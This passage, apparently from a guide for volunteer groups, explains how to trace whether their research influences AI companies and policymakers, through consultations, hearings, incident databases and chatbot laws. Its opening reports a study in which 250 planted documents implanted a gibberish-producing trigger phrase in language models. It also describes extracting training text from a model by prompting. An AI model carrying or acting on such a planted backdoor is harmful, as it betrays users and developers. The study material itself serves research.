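Much smaller amounts can matter in special cases. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a particular trigger phrase. Like "bixonimania", the phrase appeared almost nowhere else in the training data. But 250 documents are still far more than one, and training a model to respond oddly to a rare phrase is much easier than changing how it approaches honesty or animal suffering.

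A group can check whether a chatbot finds its paper by turning on web search, asking the same question about the subject several times without naming the paper, and seeing whether the answers link to it. A link shows that the search tool found the page. This is weaker evidence of influence than a citation by the company, because no employee chose the paper.

A volunteer group can test whether a model was trained on its work by turning search off, pasting in half of a distinctive paragraph and asking the model for the rest. Willison describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages of an early version of its constitution before Anthropic had published it. Anthropic's Amanda Askell then confirmed that the company had used the document in training. A long, accurate continuation of the group's paragraph would be similarly good evidence that the text was in the training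 data. A failure would prove little, since models can't recite most of the text they were trained on.

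## How policymakers use outside work, and how to trace it

Outside work is easier to trace in policy than in a company's products, because governments often have to record whom they heard from, while a company can act on research without telling anyone. A US federal agency that proposes a regulation, for example, must normally publish the text, invite comments from anyone and answer the significant ones before it issues the final version. These records seldom show why an official made a particular choice.

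### Six routes and the traces they leave

| Route | Trace | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | The submission, and sometimes an official reply | Regulations.gov and the Federal Register in the US, the "Have your say" site in the EU |
| Hearing | Witness lists, written statements, transcripts | The committee's website |
| Official report | A footnote or an acknowledgement | The report itself, or Overton, a database of policy documents and the research they cite |
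| Incident record | An entry with links to its sources | The incident database, then the footnotes of reports that use its figures |
| Lawsuit | Complaints, exhibits, rulings | Court dockets, many of them free on CourtListener |
| Direct contact with officials | Emails, calendars, lobbying disclosures | Lobbying registers, and requests under freedom of information laws |

A witness list proves that a committee chose to hear someone. A consultation archive proves only that someone sent a file.

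US agencies answer comments in the introduction to the final rule. A mention there counts as a citation on the uptake scale, but the rule itself often doesn't change. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text (reported in Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to defend their rules in court.

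Direct contact is the hardest route to trace, and it may matter most, because lobbyists can shape a rule before the public sees a draft. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Regulated firms sent most of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Groups representing the people the rules protected sent only a few general comments.

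### Whose comments change US rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) is the best-known study of business influence on US rules. It used almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 to compare what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Business commenters influenced the final rules but other commenters did not, and business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

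Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias, and none of these rules concerned AI. Businesses may also have won because their comments contained more usable detail. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

A large number of comments seems to achieve little by itself. Steven Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical comments, during 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The EPA mentioned the campaigns in its replies, but at a lower rate than other comments. Its final rules generally did not match what commenters had asked for, especially those in the campaigns. Prasad reports in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* that the average campaign comment had only 223 words, so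 it gave officials little to work with. Environmental groups sponsored 411 campaigns and industry sponsored 198, so business drowning out everyone else can't explain the weak results.

A much larger study is more encouraging for outsiders. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years and used language models to match them with the agencies' replies and final rules. Agencies had taken up a comment's wording in 10.8% of cases where it matched a provision they had rewritten, and in 26% of cases where it matched a provision that was new in the final rule.

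These percentages cover only comments that the software had already matched to a changed or new provision. People who checked a sample of the cases it labelled as direct uptake confirmed 80% of them, which would reduce the two figures to about 9% and 21%. Shared wording also can't show which commenter the agency was following, since several may have asked for the same thing.

Spangher and colleagues also tested comments written by language models. These sounded like real comments, but only 18–30% of their points matched one that a person had made about the same rule. Arguments from experience made up 5.8% of human claims and 0.8% of those from GPT-5 mini. A group of data workers that lets a chatbot draft its comment may therefore lose the first-hand experience that officials can't get from a law firm.

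### Preprints and other work from outside journals

Commenters on AI rules rely heavily on preprints. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to papers that were still preprints when cited. After adjusting for comment length and for organisations that commented more than once, the researchers found no reliable difference between universities, companies and civil society groups in their reliance on preprints.

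At equal length, comments from universities and civil society organisations contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Civil society groups also cited many kinds of source, but that isn't enough to justify Tran and colleagues' description of them as "honest brokers". A campaigner can cite a court ruling, a government report and a preprint in support of one fixed position, and the study didn't examine how commenters used their citations. It also left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and couldn't measure whether any citation affected a regulator.

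Nobody appears to have counted how often governments' own AI documents cite preprints. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) found growth in preprint citations in the US, Europe and South Korea, but it counted citations in academic papers about AI policy. Tran and colleagues cite a related study by Suh and Byrne for a rise in preprint citations from 5% to 40% in "AI policy documents", so anyone who repeats that figure should first check which documents it covers.

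*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) used the Overton database and found that AI policy documents mostly cite high-impact journals, such as *Nature* and *Science*. But Overton misses some references, particularly in local languages, and *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) notes that government documents are less likely to cite academic research than those of other organisations. A volunteer group's report could therefore inform a ministry without Overton recording a citation.

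Research also reaches governments second-hand. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 10,000 AI policy documents in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* and found that intergovernmental organisations were important go-betweens. For example, a ministry may cite an OECD report that cites a study. A group that finds no mention of its work in a national strategy can search the reports that the strategy cites.

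### The US AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and received 10,068 responses by the March deadline. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, put them online, so anyone can confirm who sent what.

Individuals sent about 93% of the responses, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank IFP. Around 95% of these concerned copyright, and most were short and hostile to AI. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 responses that organisations sent.

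The plan came out on 23 July. IAPP's *AI in every home* compared it with the comments from organisations. The plan took up AI education, energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry, all common themes in those comments. It left out three other common themes, copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, although nearly all of the 9,000 or so individuals who commented had also written about copyright. It also gave priority to opposing "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned.

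In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to compare topics and reached a similar result. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less.

Neither comparison proves that companies' comments shaped the plan. President Trump had ordered the government to remove barriers to American AI leadership before anyone commented, and many companies wanted the same. Companies also differed in what they wanted. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) found in *The People Have Spoken* that the large AI laboratories and internet platforms tended to want speed and little regulation, while older technology firms put more stress on responsible use.

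### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act called for a code of practice to help makers of general-purpose models comply with the law. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants joined from September 2024. The chairs published three drafts before the final version in July 2025.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that large technology companies had privileged access. The model makers had their own workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups took part mainly in large online meetings, where they could do little more than post questions and vote for other people's questions. Reporters Without Borders had already left the process in protest at how the drafts treated risks to reliable information.

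The Commission says that over 1,000 stakeholders contributed and that independent experts wrote the text. It had announced the separate workshops for model makers in advance, explaining that the code was for these companies, and promised to share the minutes with the other participants. Its position is partly supported by the AI Act, which allows the Commission's AI Office to invite model providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Both accounts describe the separate workshops, but they differ on whether these were fair.

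One change shows how hard it is to assign credit. The third draft made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights, and both civil society groups and members of the European Parliament objected. Under the final code, companies are to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, though the four compulsory subjects are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anyone can see the change by comparing the drafts, but can't tell from them whose objection led to it.

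Some consultations explain more about how they used responses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received over 60 responses to its published draft and describes how the text changed as a result. It doesn't name the contributors, so a group would have to publish its own response to prove that it had asked for a change.

### When a summary replaces the comments

Officials may read a summary instead of the comments. Canada received more than 64,600 answers from 11,383 people in its 2025 consultation on AI strategy, and sorted them using language models with human review. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared the official six-sentence summaries on education and trust with the answers of about 2,500 people on education and about 2,750 on trust. He classed 16.9% of the education group and 15.3%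 of the trust group as effectively excluded.

Those two figures mean little, because he counted people as excluded if their similarity to the summary was more than one standard deviation below average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people fall below that line however good the summary is. The differences between groups are more informative. 78.6% of people who criticised how schools adopt educational technology fell below the line, as did 88.1% of those who distrusted technology and its oversight, but nobody who wrote about workforce skills did. The study can't show whether the software or the civil servants dropped the critics' views.

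Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, found little sign that governments had used the comments they received in AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Few people responded. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. A group that responds to a consultation should publish its full submission so that readers can check whether the official summary left it out.

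### Volunteer records of AI incidents

Some groups supply policymakers with a running record of harm. The AI Incident Database has been public since 2020, and anyone can submit a link to a report, usually a news story. Editors decide whether the report describes a new incident or one already listed. AIAAIC, which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, also relies on volunteers and public sources. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so its total isn't comparable with the AI Incident Database's.

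In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria that drew partly on the AI Incident Database. The US standards agency NIST lists a paper about the database among the references in its guidance on managing AI risk. Stanford University's AI Index has used figures from both projects. The OECD also runs its own incident monitor, which finds cases by automatically scanning news stories, so it depends on the press, as the volunteers do.

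That dependence on news coverage distorts the counts. A fault in a famous chatbot makes news in English within hours, while a faulty benefits system in a poor country may never be reported. If journalists report 2% of incidents one year and 3% the next, the count rises by half even if the number of incidents stays the same. Entries also vary in scale. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Dutch scandal in which tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, but one fake video can also get its own entry.

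Past totals also change as editors add older cases. The 2024 AI Index reported 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition reported 233 for 2024 and called this a 56.4% increase, which implies that the total for 2023 had grown to 149. Comparing the two published totals would give an increase of 89%. An adviser shouldn't quote a trend from these databases as the rate at which AI causes harm.

### From families' accounts to chatbot laws

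In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots' "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safeguards including independent audits, with auditors free to publish without a company's approval. The Stanford study of chat logs from the Human Line Project and other sources came out in March 2026, so it can't have prompted the letter. The first two state laws on companion chatbots came before the letter, so the letter can't have prompted them.

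| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son |
| January 2025 | A California senator, Steve Padilla, introduces SB 243 on companion chatbots |
| May 2025 | New York passes its law on AI companions |
| June–August 2025 | Newspapers report delusions and deaths among chatbot users |
| August 2025 | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue OpenAI over his death |
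| September 2025 | Garcia and Raine's father testify in the US Senate |
| October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 |
| December 2025 | The 42 attorneys general send their letter |
| March 2026 | The Stanford study appears |

New York requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person. California requires a similar procedure. Companies there must also remind users they know are minors, every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. California also lets people sue if a violation harms them.

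Testimony gave legislators identifiable people to respond to. Garcia spoke publicly for SB 243, and Padilla, the bill's sponsor, cited her son's death when he argued for it. This is good evidence that her account mattered to him. One family's story was also enough to suggest that a company had no working procedure when a child needed one.

Journalists found cases and, in one instance, obtained a document that no family could have. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Eleven days later, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety and referred to the revelations about Meta. That reference is far stronger evidence of influence than timing alone, because the officials named what had alarmed them.

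Lawsuits put private conversations on the public record. The Raines' complaint quoted their son's chats at length and alleged that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. A complaint gives only one side, and a court may never test it, especially if the case settles. Even so, officials learned from it what to ask the company for. The December letter described several deaths that lawsuits or newspapers had already made public.

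Research contributed less before December 2025. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers that spring and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. The survey showed that many children were exposed but didn't measure how many were harmed. Spiral-Bench and Tim Hua's tests had appeared in August. An official could have learned from either that some models encouraged delusions more than others, but there is no public sign that either reached the attorneys general. The Stanford study could inform later laws, and its figures on how chatbots answer suicidal users are directly relevant to the procedures that New York and California require.

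Accounts from Human Line's members may well have reached the attorneys general through the journalists and lawyers the group worked with. To confirm this, someone would need to match a case in the letter to one the group had brought to a reporter or lawyer, or find a record of contact with one of the offices.

### How to test a claim that a group influenced a law

Suppose a volunteer group says it got the three-hour reminder into California's law. An adviser or journalist could run the following tests in order, and stop as soon as the claim fails one.

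1. Ask the group which words in the law it is claiming and what it did to get them. "We helped to pass SB 243" is too vague to check.
2. Find the first version of the bill that contains those words. The group's work must be older. The legislature's website dates every version, and the DOI of a preprint's first version can date the work.
3. Look for the same idea elsewhere. New York had passed a three-hour reminder in May 2025, so California's legislators could have copied it without hearing from the group.
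4. Look for contact. Check the witness lists, the submissions and the sponsor's public statements, and request emails where the law allows. California's committee staff publish an analysis of each bill that lists its supporters and opponents.
5. Look for credit from the other side, such as a footnote, a speech or a staff member's confirmation. Ask the staff member "Where did this provision come from?" before mentioning the group.
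6. List everything the group asked for, including what it didn't get. An early version of SB 243 would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people chatting, and legislators removed it. Some child-safety groups withdrew their support after such changes, so a group's name on an early list of supporters doesn't show that it wanted the final law.
7. Consider whether the law would have passed anyway. *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns aimed at US agencies, suggests that groups decide whether to mobilise the public partly according to how likely they think they are to win. A campaign followed by a victory may then show good judgement about when to campaign. Similar bills in states where the group did nothing offer a rough comparison.
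8. Write down the strongest claim that the evidence supports. If the trail ends at step 4, the group can say "We gave evidence to the committee." If the sponsor's office confirms that it took the wording from the group's submission, the group can say "The senator adopted our wording." Saying "The law passed because of us" would also require good evidence at step 7, which few groups will ever have.
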